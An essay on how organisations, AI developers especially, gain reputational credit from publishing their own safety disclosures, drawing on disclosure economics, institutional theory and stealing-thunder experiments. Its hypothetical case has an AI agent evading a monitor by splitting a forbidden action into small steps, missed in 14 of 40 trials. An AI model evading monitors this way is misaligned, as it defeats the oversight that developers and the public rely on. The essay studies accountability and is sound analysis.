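# How organisations turn internal safety disclosures into reputational credit, and which disclosure rules resist it

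## What it means for a safety disclosure to serve a company's reputation

Companies that make hazardous products usually learn about the hazards before anyone else does, through an employee's observation, a bad test result or a recorded machine failure. Information about a hazard that originates inside an organisation is an internal safety disclosure. Some of it reaches the public later, often because the company publishes it, and publishing its own bad news can make a company look honest. The company may well be honest, but it can also get credit for honesty when its account is partial or the hazard remains.

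Much of what outsiders know about the risks of advanced AI comes from documents that the developers write themselves. The best known is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a standing policy in which the developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to certain steps if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Developers also publish incident reports, and a few publish whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can raise concerns and what protection they get. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He covered 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, and resigned in October 2026 because he thought the company was not careful enough. OpenAI replied,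 according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of AI documentation, lists regulators, hospitals, schools and public agencies among those who depend on it, and criticises many system cards as too general to act on or closed to outside auditors. *Policy Cards* (2025) points out an inherent limit of system cards, which is that they describe how a developer tested a system but do not bind anyone to a rule about how the system must behave.

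### An engineer's memo

Suppose an engineer named Ruth works for an AI developer. In three weeks the company will release an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. A separate program, the monitor, watches the agent and should raise an alarm whenever the agent tries to use a computer without permission. Ruth runs 40 trials in which the agent splits a forbidden action into small steps. The monitor raises no alarm in 14 of the trials, or 35%.

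She writes her manager a one-page memo that gives the miss rate and warns that the monitor has had this flaw since March, so any safety test that has relied on it since then may be wrong. She recommends holding the release until someone has repaired the monitor and repeated the trials. She also mentions that two colleagues raised the same worry in the spring and heard nothing back.

Ruth's manager agrees that the flaw is real and schedules the repeat trials for the quarter after launch. In the summary he sends up, he keeps the miss rate but drops the recommendation, because launch dates are decided in another meeting. Nobody has lied, and a real policy allows roughly this outcome. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, and an investigator then collects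 documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts. It may then refer the matter to senior leadership or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already making the decision. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation", because the goal is to help the company make the best safety decisions by giving staff extra channels for their concerns. It adds, fairly, that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith, so an employee may not be fully satisfied with the result. Under such rules, a review of Ruth's memo could establish who made the decision without determining whether the monitor works.

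Delay itself does harm. Ida Nowers of the whistleblowing charity Protect told Biebuyck (2019), who was writing for the accountancy body ICAEW, that people whose concerns lead to nothing generally stop raising them after two attempts. Ruth's two colleagues may already have given up.

The lawyers come next, and the sentence about March worries them most because the company has already published results from those tests. They advise leaving it out until somebody confirms it, and they move the discussion under attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep legal advice out of court. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, found no assurance in the policy that OpenAI would not claim privilege over discussions of a report. AIWI also passed on a warning from the National Whistleblower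 Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and not the whistleblower's.

Some cuts made in legal review are sensible. For example, a full description of how to evade the monitor would help anyone who wanted to do it. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, partly on national security grounds, but accepts their right to make protected disclosures, which are reports for which the law forbids retaliation against the worker. However, a reader outside the company cannot tell whether a cut was made for security or to avoid embarrassment.

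The communications team then works on the wording. "Missed 14 of 40" becomes "missed some cases", and then "our testing identified an opportunity to strengthen monitoring". This step is the hardest to document because companies rarely publish drafts, so the nearest evidence comes from finished text. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. In the web articles of 2024, they counted 687 uses of "safe" and related words and seven of "ethics" and its variants. They compared this with earlier writing on ethics-washing, where ethics "becomes a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The counts show which vocabulary OpenAI prefers, but a company that put safety first would also use the word often, and word counts can't show what an engineer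 originally wrote.

The system card finally appears, with two sentences on the subject: "Before launch, a member of staff raised a concern about monitoring through our internal channels. We reviewed it and are strengthening our safeguards." Both sentences are true, but they omit the miss rate, the doubt about earlier tests, the advice to wait and the silence in the spring. This is selective disclosure, in which a company publishes some relevant facts and withholds others, so that the published part misleads. A hospital manager who read the two sentences would probably be reassured.

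### What a company can take credit for

Ruth's memo contains more than one kind of disclosure, and companies have a different degree of control over each. Her advice to hold the release is a worker's concern. Because it is a named person's judgement, managers can dispute it and she can suffer for it. The 14 misses are a test result, which is harder to dispute, although the company decides which tests to run and which to publish. If the agent later broke into somebody's computer, the log of that event would be an incident record. Companies have the least control over this kind of disclosure, since the victim may hold evidence too.

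The simplest way to turn any of these into credit is to cite the disclosure itself, as the invented system card does. Something similar, though more respectable, happened when OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with figures on how often its models make things up, produce harmful content or let users get round their safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* described the page as a response to claims that the company did not take safety seriously. The figures are useful, but whether they answer those claims depends on what OpenAI does about them.

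A company can also cite its speak-up channel, which is its own route for raising concerns, such as a hotline or an anonymous form. OpenAI's announcement features the Integrity Line, which has taken anonymous reports since April 2024. A reader learns from this that staff can speak, but nothing about what any of them has said. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic described its staff channels on a public page of commitments while it had no public whistleblowing policy. (Anthropic has since released one on breaches of its own safety framework, according to AIWI.) OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, a few months after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the question of how much of it was PR.

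A company can also publicise the number of reports it receives. "Staff raised 41 concerns this year and we reviewed every one" sounds good, and so does "staff raised only two". A low count may mean few hazards or frightened employees, and a high one may mean trust or serious trouble, so a press office can present either as good news. AIWI gives the same warning about low counts in *AI Companies*, the page of its campaign for public whistleblowing policies. AI developers do not seem to use this method yet. AIWI rated six of them and found that none published outcomes from their whistleblowing systems. The practice is common elsewhere, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their cases.

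### Conversion and earned credit

An organisation converts an internal safety disclosure when it uses the disclosure as evidence that it is open. Conversion is harmful when the organisation gets credit whether or not it has reported fully or fixed the problem. The credit is earned when the account is complete and the organisation has fixed the problem.

Ruth's company could have earned credit for its disclosure by publishing the 14 misses, naming the earlier tests that the flaw affected, holding the release, repairing the monitor and publishing the repeat trials. Its press office could then have publicised this work as widely as it liked. The credit would have been earned even if the company had acted only to look good, because the monitor would still have been repaired.

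Four questions help an outsider to tell the two apart:

- Who chose what to publish?
- What did they leave out?
- What changed afterwards?
- What happened to the person who spoke?

In Ruth's case, the company made every choice about disclosure. A disclosure regime can limit that choice by setting what a company must report, to whom and when, who checks the report, and the penalty for failing to comply. An outside evaluator can limit it further, particularly an embedded assessor, who works inside the developer with access to its internal systems, documents or staff.

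Omissions are the hardest to judge from outside because readers can't see what was left out. Several audits have tried to measure the gaps in system cards, but an outsider could learn of Ruth's warning about March only by reading the memo or talking to Ruth.

Repeating the same 40 trials gives strong evidence of what changed, while a promise to strengthen safeguards gives only weak evidence. An organisation's practice can differ widely from the formal policy it displays, a gap that organisation theorists call decoupling. AIWI wants developers to publish summaries of what they put right, along with retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who "left" after reporting.

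Companies can easily hide what happens to someone who raises a safety concern, because they can use contracts to keep that person quiet. A non-disparagement clause forbids a current or former employee from criticising the employer. In 2024 it emerged that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they broke such terms. Axios's *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had to back down. That June, employees of several AI companies signed the Right to Warn letter, which asked companies to stop enforcing these clauses, create an anonymous route for concerns, support open criticism and end retaliation. Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*. Even a public departure may not settle what happened, as in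 the dispute between OpenAI and three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026, which KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covered.

### Greenwashing, safetywashing and a hypothesis

Critics already have names for similar practices. Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving money on laundry. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 forum post, applied the idea to AI. It opens with the oil company Chevron, which spends heavily to advertise a butterfly preserve that costs little to maintain, and proposes the new word for misleadingly presenting projects as good for AI safety. The term may be older than the post, since a commenter remembered hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018.

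Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, added a definition and a list of harms. The most relevant harm here is that a company approved for looking safe has less reason to do the expensive work of being safe. A research paper, also named *Safetywashing* (2024), applied the word to companies that present gains in a model's general ability as safety progress, and listed public relations as one of three causes of the practice. *Safety Washing* (2026) uses the term for the way current tests overestimate safety. These uses share a core meaning, presenting work or documents as safety progress when they do little for safety, and this is the sense that fits system cards and safety frameworks.

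Conversion is narrower and a bit stranger, because the company gains credit from bad news. Unlike Chevron, which advertised its butterflies, Ruth's company is advertising a complaint. The closest academic term is probably "transparency-washing", which Zalnieriute (2021) uses for corporate talk of openness that draws attention to small points of procedure and away from real accountability.

A reader of *Beware safety-washing* objected that anyone can measure a factory's carbon emissions, but nobody has an agreed measure of doing AI safety correctly, so the accusation is easy to make and hard to prove. This objection applies to all these words when critics use them about AI. The four questions avoid part of the problem, because an outsider with access doesn't have to decide what safe AI would look like before checking whether a company repeated a trial or left out a figure.

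It is therefore still a hypothesis that AI developers' public safety reporting is exposed to harmful conversion. Company policies, word counts and complaints from former staff make it plausible, but none of them shows how the contents of a real memo were reported in a real system card. There is also evidence against it. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy grew from three pages to 13 between 2024 and 2026, and AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for publishing the first version, publishing it gave critics a specific text to assess. If the hypothesis is right, comparing internal records with published accounts should reveal omissions that favour the company, and companies should receive praise whether or not they fixed the fault. If it is wrong, praise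 should go mainly to companies that fixed it.

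## What theory predicts about organisations that report on themselves

Economists have an argument that would make harmful conversion nearly impossible if it applied to Ruth's company. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with a box of apples. The buyer can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and she knows that the seller has counted them. He can be vague or say nothing, but he can't lie, because she can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. If he says the box holds at least six, she should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. If he says nothing, she should assume that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way gains nothing from being vague, so he gives the exact number.

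Economists call this unravelling. Suppose five AI developers have each tested a monitor like the one Ruth tested, with miss rates of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%. Readers know these five rates but not which developer has which. If no developer publishes its rate, readers assume each has the average, 25%. This makes the developers with 5% and 15% look worse than they are, so they publish. The remaining three average 35%, so the developer with 25% publishes too. The last two average 40%, so the developer with 35% publishes. Readers can then work out that the only developer that hasn't published has a rate of 45%.

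Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is extreme scepticism, which means assuming that anything he withholds is very bad, and the salesman's best response is to tell her everything. Milgrom explicitly assumed that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. The result doesn't require competition. Grossman showed that even a monopolist will disclose poor quality, so a duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

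The argument covers only statements that somebody can check. Grossman contrasted a label that promises ten oranges with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Missed 14 of 40" can be checked, like the label, while "we are strengthening our safeguards" is closer to the doctor's claim. Where nobody can check quality directly, Grossman suggested that a warranty could replace a checkable statement, because buyers would be suspicious of a seller who refused to pay for breakdowns. An AI developer could likewise offer to pay for the damage if its monitor failed. However, Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas the damage an AI agent does also depends on who is using it and for what.

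### When readers don't know what the company knows

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the buyer knows the seller has counted the apples. Ruth's 40 trials don't appear on any public list, so if the system card had left out monitoring, a reader could not have told whether the company had found a problem or had never looked for one.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors aren't sure the managers have it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this answer. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether managers know nothing or are withholding bad news, so they punish silence less harshly than bad news deserves, and managers disclose only some of what they know.

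How much a developer can hide depends on how sure readers are that it ran the test. Suppose a safety test is scored from 0 to 100, where high is good and every score is equally likely, and readers think there is a 50% chance that a given developer has run it. A developer that has run it will publish any score above about 41 and hide anything lower. Some silent developers never ran the test and would score 50 on average, while others are hiding scores that average about 21. Together they average about 41, so a developer that scored 41 does equally well by publishing or staying silent. If readers are 90% sure that the developer ran the test, the cut-off drops to 24, and at 99% it drops to 9. Hiding stops completely only when readers are certain.

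This suggests requiring developers to announce each safety test before running it. Readers would then know which results existed, and missing ones would look bad. The rule would work without forcing anyone to publish a result, provided readers are as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer. It would do nothing about trials that an engineer like Ruth runs on her own initiative, which may be the most informative ones.

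The problem also arises outside companies. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper, finds that unravelling also stops with witnesses when listeners are unsure about both the facts and how much the witness knows about them.

Organisations can also have innocent reasons for withholding information. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) presents a theory of selective disclosure by managers who hold some facts that would cost the firm money if disclosed and others that wouldn't. AI developers can also cite security as a reason for leaving things out, so a reader who assumed the worst about every gap in a system card would sometimes be unfair.

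Jung and Kwon noticed that when investors learn bad news independently, managers release figures they had been withholding to show that things are less bad than investors fear. Suppose an outside researcher announced that the monitor misses half of all split-up actions, and Ruth's company replied the next morning that the true figure was 35%. The reply would reassure people about the monitor, but it would also prove that the company had been withholding the figure.

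### Punishing half the truth

If a company isn't penalised for staying silent, it can publish only its successes. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as disclosing good news about environmental or social performance while withholding some of the bad. They give the example of Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater systems when only 3 of its 26 cruise ships had them. Those three sailed under Alaska's strict law. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, likewise describe firms that look transparent because they report their milder impacts.

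Lyon and Maxwell's model has one company with two projects. Each project succeeds with probability *r*, which adds *u* to the company's value, or fails, which adds only the smaller amount *d*. The manager learns how each project turned out with probability θ. He may withhold what he knows but not lie about it, and he wants investors to value the company as highly as possible. If he reports a success without accounting for both projects, an activist investigates. With probability α the activist proves that he hid a failure and runs a campaign that costs the company *P*. The expected penalty is therefore α*P*, and what matters is its size relative to the most that the company could gain by hiding a failure:

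η = α*P* / (*u* − *d*)

A manager who knows of one success and one failure can report both, report only the success, or say nothing. When η is zero, he always reports only the success. When η is below one half, his choice depends on what people expected of the company. A company with a poor reputation reports both, because people expected the failure but not the success. A company that everyone expects to succeed has little to gain from announcing a success, so it stays silent to avoid the activist. The temptation to greenwash by reporting only the success is strongest for companies with reputations between these extremes.

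When η reaches 1, greenwashing no longer pays for anyone. Companies with *r* below 1/(2 − θ) report everything and those above it report nothing. Take *u* as 1, *d* as 0, an expected penalty of 1 and a company whose projects succeed 80% of the time. Its value to investors after each report, less any expected penalty, works out as follows:

| How often the manager learns a project's outcome | Reports only the success | Reports both | Says nothing |
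|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

In the top row, the manager may well know nothing, so investors are lenient about silence and he says nothing. In the bottom row, they assume a silent manager is hiding something, so he does better to report both. Lyon and Maxwell warn that penalties for partial disclosure can make a company "clam up". They call the companies at risk "uninformed greens", meaning companies that expect good results but know little about their actual ones.

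An AI developer with a good reputation for safety and a limited testing programme would fit that description. If critics attacked every system card that admitted one problem and omitted another, such a developer might publish shorter cards. A developer with a worse reputation and a thorough testing programme would be more likely to publish everything.

The model's remedy is to improve what the company knows about itself and make sure outsiders know it has done so. Lyon and Maxwell had in mind environmental management systems, which are procedures for measuring a firm's impacts. As θ approaches 1, companies with mixed records move towards full disclosure. But a manager facing a failure would rather not have such a system, because it removes the excuse of ignorance, and nothing else in the model gives the company a reason to adopt one. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policy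 that encourages or requires these systems. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to carry out a known set of tests.

The timing of the audit also matters. An accident two years later would show that Ruth's monitor was faulty, but not that the company knew about the fault when it published its system card. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that nobody can punish partial disclosure by looking at final outcomes alone. Somebody independent has to find out what the company knew at the time, and an embedded assessor or a dated memo could provide that evidence.

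One limit of the model is that the activist follows a fixed rule instead of choosing a strategy. Another is that the company can change what it says about its projects but not how safe they are, so a drop in greenwashing in the model does not mean that the projects have become safer.

### How much credit an admission deserves

Investors in the greenwashing model count only the failure a company admits and give it no credit for the admission. An admission can earn the company reputational credit only if the reader treats it as evidence about the company's character. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the admission should impress such a reader.

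Publishing an alarming test result should improve a developer's reputation only slightly if careless developers publish such results nearly as often as careful ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful, and believes that careful developers publish alarming results 80% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time. Among 100 developers with an alarming result, half of them careful, 40 careful developers and 30 careless ones would publish. Careful developers make up 40 of those 70, so seeing a developer publish should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 57%.

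Now suppose the reader wrongly believes that careless developers publish only 20% of the time, perhaps because admitting a fault seems unlike them. She would then expect 10 careless publishers instead of 30 and put the chance that this one is careful at 80%. The difference between 80% and 57% is credit that the company has not earned. If readers reward admissions this generously, careless developers will learn to make them, and each admission will bring less credit than the one before.

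If she knows that a developer had a result to publish, silence should lower her estimate of the chance that the developer is careful. Ten careful developers and 20 careless ones stay quiet, so a silent developer has a 33% chance of being careful. If she doesn't know whether a result exists, she can't confidently draw this conclusion, which is the same problem Dye described.

If the law makes both kinds of developer publish, all 100 do so and the reader's estimate stays at 50%, because the reader learns nothing about a company from the fact that it published. (Milgrom calls such a signal "neutral", meaning equally likely whatever the truth is.) The reader can still learn from what the reports contain. Suppose the law also requires each developer to say what it did about the alarming result, and that 90% of careful developers repair the fault and repeat the trials, compared with 30% of careless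 ones. A report of a repair and repeat trials raises the estimate to 75%, and a report without them lowers it to 12.5%.

Under compulsory publication, companies therefore get credit for repairing a problem rather than for admitting it, as they should. Publication doesn't by itself make companies more careful, and giving credit for repairs works only if somebody checks that they were made.

All the percentages here are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI developers. The effect could even run the other way. If careful developers held back more results for security reasons, or careless ones published without thinking about the consequences, readers should think slightly worse of a company that publishes an alarming result.

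### The price of owning up

A company may face a fine as well as readers' disapproval, and whether it reports a hazard to a regulator depends on what happens if it doesn't. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses how an authority should treat people who report their own harmful acts.

If the fine is 100 and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out, keeping quiet costs the company 20 on average. A risk-neutral company, which considers just the average cost, will report only if the fine for reporting is 20 or less. If the regulator sets that fine at 20, causing harm still costs the company 20 on average, so the rule discourages harm as much as before. Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits. The regulator saves the effort of detecting companies that report, and those companies face a certain fine instead of a gamble. A company that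 dislikes risk would pay a little more than 20 for that certainty.

Companies that keep quiet must still face a 20% chance of being caught. For many AI hazards the chance is probably much lower, since only a few employees may know about a flaw like the one in Ruth's monitor. If the chance is 5%, the company will report the flaw only if the fine for a reported flaw is 5 or less. If protecting whistleblowers raised the chance to 50%, that limit would rise to 50, so the protection can make companies report on themselves even when no employee uses it.

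Turning disclosures into reputational credit can help bring hazards to light. Suppose the press praises companies that disclose hazards, and the praise is worth 10 to this company. It will now report at any fine up to 30. However, if the regulator leaves the fine for reporting companies at 20, the praise reduces this company's net penalty for the harm to 10, and the next company has less reason to avoid causing harm. To get the reports without weakening deterrence, the regulator would have to raise the fine for reporting companies by the value of the praise, which it would struggle to estimate.

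The calculation also assumes that a company reports everything or nothing. Ruth's company could instead tell the regulator that the monitor "missed some cases" and pay the lower fine without disclosing its doubts about the tests since March. To prevent this, the regulator would have to impose the full fine of 100 for an incomplete report. A company can also report only what it knows. If the law punishes concealment but never requires tests, the cheapest way to comply is to avoid running trials like Ruth's, much as a manager in the greenwashing model would prefer not to have a system that measures his failures.

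### Policies that nobody connects to the work

In all these models, somebody decides what to hide. Nobody quite did so in Ruth's company, where her manager, the lawyers and the communications team each made a defensible cut, and the policy on raising concerns was in force throughout. Sociologists have an explanation that doesn't require anyone to intend concealment.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to. The rules that society treats as rational work like myths, because an organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not they help it do its work. When the official structure does not fit the daily work, organisations usually decouple the two, leaving the gap open and cutting back on the internal coordination and control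 that would close it. This cutback matters most for safety, because an organisation that depends on the gap has a reason not to inspect it.

*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of later research, explains that organisations facing the same expectations also start to look alike. If several AI developers publish similar safety frameworks, readers can't tell from the documents alone whether the developers have all found a good method or have each copied what a responsible developer is supposed to have.

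Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how courts treat the structures employers create in response to anti-discrimination law, such as grievance procedures, evaluation procedures and anti-harassment policies. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these structures became symbols of compliance, first within American organisations and eventually among judges. They also found that lawyers and judges tend to infer from the mere presence of the structures that an employer doesn't discriminate. They call this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's idea of compliance comes from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Edelman developed the theory in *Working Law* (2016), which has a chapter on courts' deference to symbolic compliance.

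Courts sometimes reject the myth and hold the employer liable anyway, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, an academic podcast on Edelman's earlier work. AI safety law could still face a similar problem. A law that required developers to have "appropriate" ways for staff to raise concerns would leave open what "appropriate" meant. If the developers' own lawyers defined it first, a hotline and a 13-page policy could become the accepted answer, and a regulator might never ask what happened to memos like Ruth's.

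Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) make a serious counterargument in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning what companies do and say about their duties to society. They argue that a gap between a company's words and its actions isn't necessarily bad and can stimulate improvement. In their view, talk is a kind of action, and a company that announces an ideal it doesn't yet meet has given people something to measure it against. An engineer could quote that ideal to her manager, or a journalist to the chief executive.

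The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive described public statements as a "commitment device", according to *Tweet this*, Emerald Publishing's summary of her research. People whose job is to produce such statements may overrate their effect. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, is more cautious. It describes how managers who keep repeating ideals that practice contradicts create tensions among their staff, who eventually disengage. A better outcome requires talk that leaves room for disagreement.

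The reply is also stronger for promises than for descriptions of past events. Critics can hold a company to "We will not release an agent until its monitor has passed repeat trials", but "we reviewed the concern" commits it to nothing. Most of the sentences in Ruth's system card describe past events, so little in it could bind the company later.

### What evidence could prove these theories wrong

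These accounts disagree about why companies disclose, and each has consequences that somebody could check:

- Developers should be readier to publish bad results from tests that outsiders know about than from tests that outsiders have never heard of. If a comparison with internal records found that they published the same share of bad results from both, readers' uncertainty would not be what makes silence safe.
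- When critics start to punish one-sided reports, such reports should become rarer, and some well-regarded companies with weak internal testing should publish less than before. A rise in disclosure by every kind of company would count against Lyon and Maxwell. (They cite a study in which shareholder pressure drew more carbon reporting from firms in environmentally sensitive industries than from others, which fits only the more cheerful half of their prediction.)
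- Readers who reason by Bayes' rule should give less credit for an admission when the law required it, and more when the company has repaired the fault. If people admire a compulsory admission as much as a voluntary one, or an unrepaired fault as much as a repaired one, companies can collect credit they haven't earned.
- Companies should report themselves more often when detection becomes more likely or the fine for reporting falls. If changes in either made no difference, something other than Kaplow and Shavell's arithmetic would be driving the reports.
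- After a company publishes a safety policy, Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that the gap between policy and practice can persist for years without costing the company its legitimacy. Christensen and his co-authors give reasons to expect the gap to narrow, especially where staff can quote the policy and argue about it. A single year's data can't separate the two, since both allow for a gap at the start, so the test is to follow the same companies over time and count the faults they fix.

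## Experiments on how people judge organisations that disclose their own faults

Bayes' rule describes how much credit readers should give a company for admitting a fault, but in practice they may give more. Psychologists have tested this for more than thirty years, mostly by telling students about a wrongdoer and varying who reveals the wrongdoing. Researchers use the term "stealing thunder" for cases where wrongdoers reveal it themselves before anyone else can, an idea that comes from trial lawyers.

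### Owning up first

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle ran two simulated trials for *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. In one version a damaging fact about the defendant never came up, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence revealed it first. Jurors viewed the defendant more favourably when the defence revealed the fact than when the prosecutor did, apparently because they found the defence more credible. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams later found that revealing the fact first worked on mock jurors even when the lawyer did not try to play it down.

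Other researchers, including Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) and Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), applied the idea to companies in trouble. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies, among others, for the general result that people think better of wrongdoers who reveal their own faults than of those whom somebody else exposes.

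Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a pooled estimate, but it covers only their own six experiments, with 1,573 undergraduates in Canada and Spain. All six concerned an individual doctor or politician, not a company. In the main experiment, 201 students read about Brian Wallace, a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. They rated his trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 9, at 3.76 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and at 4.75 when Wallace did. Across all six experiments, the effect of owning up on trustworthiness was *r* = 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This small effect explains about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The effects on credibility (0.09) and expertise (0.08) were smaller.

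Some students also read that Brian had come forward because he didn't want to break the public's trust. Others read that his team had found the donation through an "extensive investigation". Neither addition gave any more detail about the donation itself, yet they raised his trustworthiness to 5.63 and 5.73. The paper reports an *r* of 0.13 for these additions too, and concludes that explaining a confession roughly doubles the benefit of making it. That second 0.13 looks like a mistake. The test statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, is 7.0 for confessing and 3.6 for the explanations, and the paper's other results imply that 3.6 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.07. The explanations still helped Brian, but probably about half as much as the paper claims.

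The same result applies to Ruth's system card. An earlier study by Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar (2021) found that people reward detailed confessions more than vague ones, which would favour "missed 14 of 40" over "missed some cases". But Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that wrongdoers who can't or won't give details of the fault can give details of the confession instead. From "A member of staff raised a concern about monitoring through our internal channels", readers learn how the company heard of a problem but almost nothing about the problem itself. The researchers add that the details of the confession have to be flattering. A boss who confessed because a junior employee was threatening to blow the whistle would do better to leave that out.

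In the pooled data, whether Brian had put things right made no measurable difference to his ratings, which offers some support for the idea of harmful conversion. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because only one of the six experiments, with 213 Spanish students, varied the repair separately from the confession. In each of the others, either every student read about a repair, none did, or only those who also read an explanation did. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) varied the timing of the news, the openness of the message and the quality of the follow-up in one experiment, and stresses the importance of follow-up action.

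### When owning up stops helping

These studies compare disclosing a fault with having somebody else expose it. A company that says nothing and is never found out may do better than one that confesses. Vaughan-Johnston's team didn't include a group who heard of no wrongdoing, because they had little doubt that the wrongdoing would hurt Brian. The studies therefore show that stealing thunder limits the damage from bad news, but not that an admission makes a company look better than it did before, which the strongest form of conversion would require.

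Even so, the team cite a 2018 study in which job applicants who admitted a tarnished past seemed more credible when nobody else was likely to have discovered it. This fits the Bayesian argument that a voluntary admission should count for more than a forced one. It also suggests that a company could earn unusually high credit for admitting something like Ruth's finding, which outsiders had almost no chance of discovering.

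*Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that disclosing its own fault helped a company when people were not explicitly aware that its message was meant to persuade them. The tactic worked better on people who were already attached to the brand, and it did not change how serious they thought the crisis was. Some experimental evidence suggests that owning up protects a brand after a moral failing but gives it no advantage after it has sold a harmful product, and a faulty monitor is closer to a harmful product. *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* (Zhou and Shin) compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that the strategy may not work equally well everywhere.

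Companies admit their faults less often than they should, judging by the student experiments. *How to tell the crisis* describes a familiar conflict in which crisis advisers urge quick and full disclosure while organisations hesitate for fear of the legal and social consequences. The two sentences from Ruth's company admit that it received a concern without admitting a fault, a compromise that should satisfy both its lawyers and its press office.

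### Admitting to a bias

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied conflicts of interest in which advisers gain if their clients make a particular choice. They found that disclosing the conflict could make the advice more biased, and that people still did not discount the advice enough.

An invented example shows how this can leave the client worse off. Suppose she has to guess the value of a jar of coins and earns more the closer she gets, while her adviser, who has seen the jar more closely, earns more the higher she guesses. The jar holds $20. If he doesn't disclose how he is paid, he says $23, and she takes off $1 out of ordinary caution and guesses $22. If he has to disclose it, he says $28, and she takes off $4 and guesses $24. The disclosure makes her more sceptical, but it also doubles her error and increases the adviser's earnings.

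Cain and colleagues gave two reasons why the adviser raises his figure. He expects the person he advises to discount what he says, so he exaggerates to compensate. He also feels morally licensed, because he thinks it is fairer to push his own interest once he has warned her. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, examines both mechanisms again and presents a model of when disclosure backfires.

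Not every laboratory has found this. Cain and Banker (2020) review the conflicting results in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and report that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm in some experiments. They argue, however, that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point is good, and it applies to Ruth's company, where nobody set out to deceive. Readers looking for a liar may not discount enough for a manager who sincerely believes the launch can go ahead.

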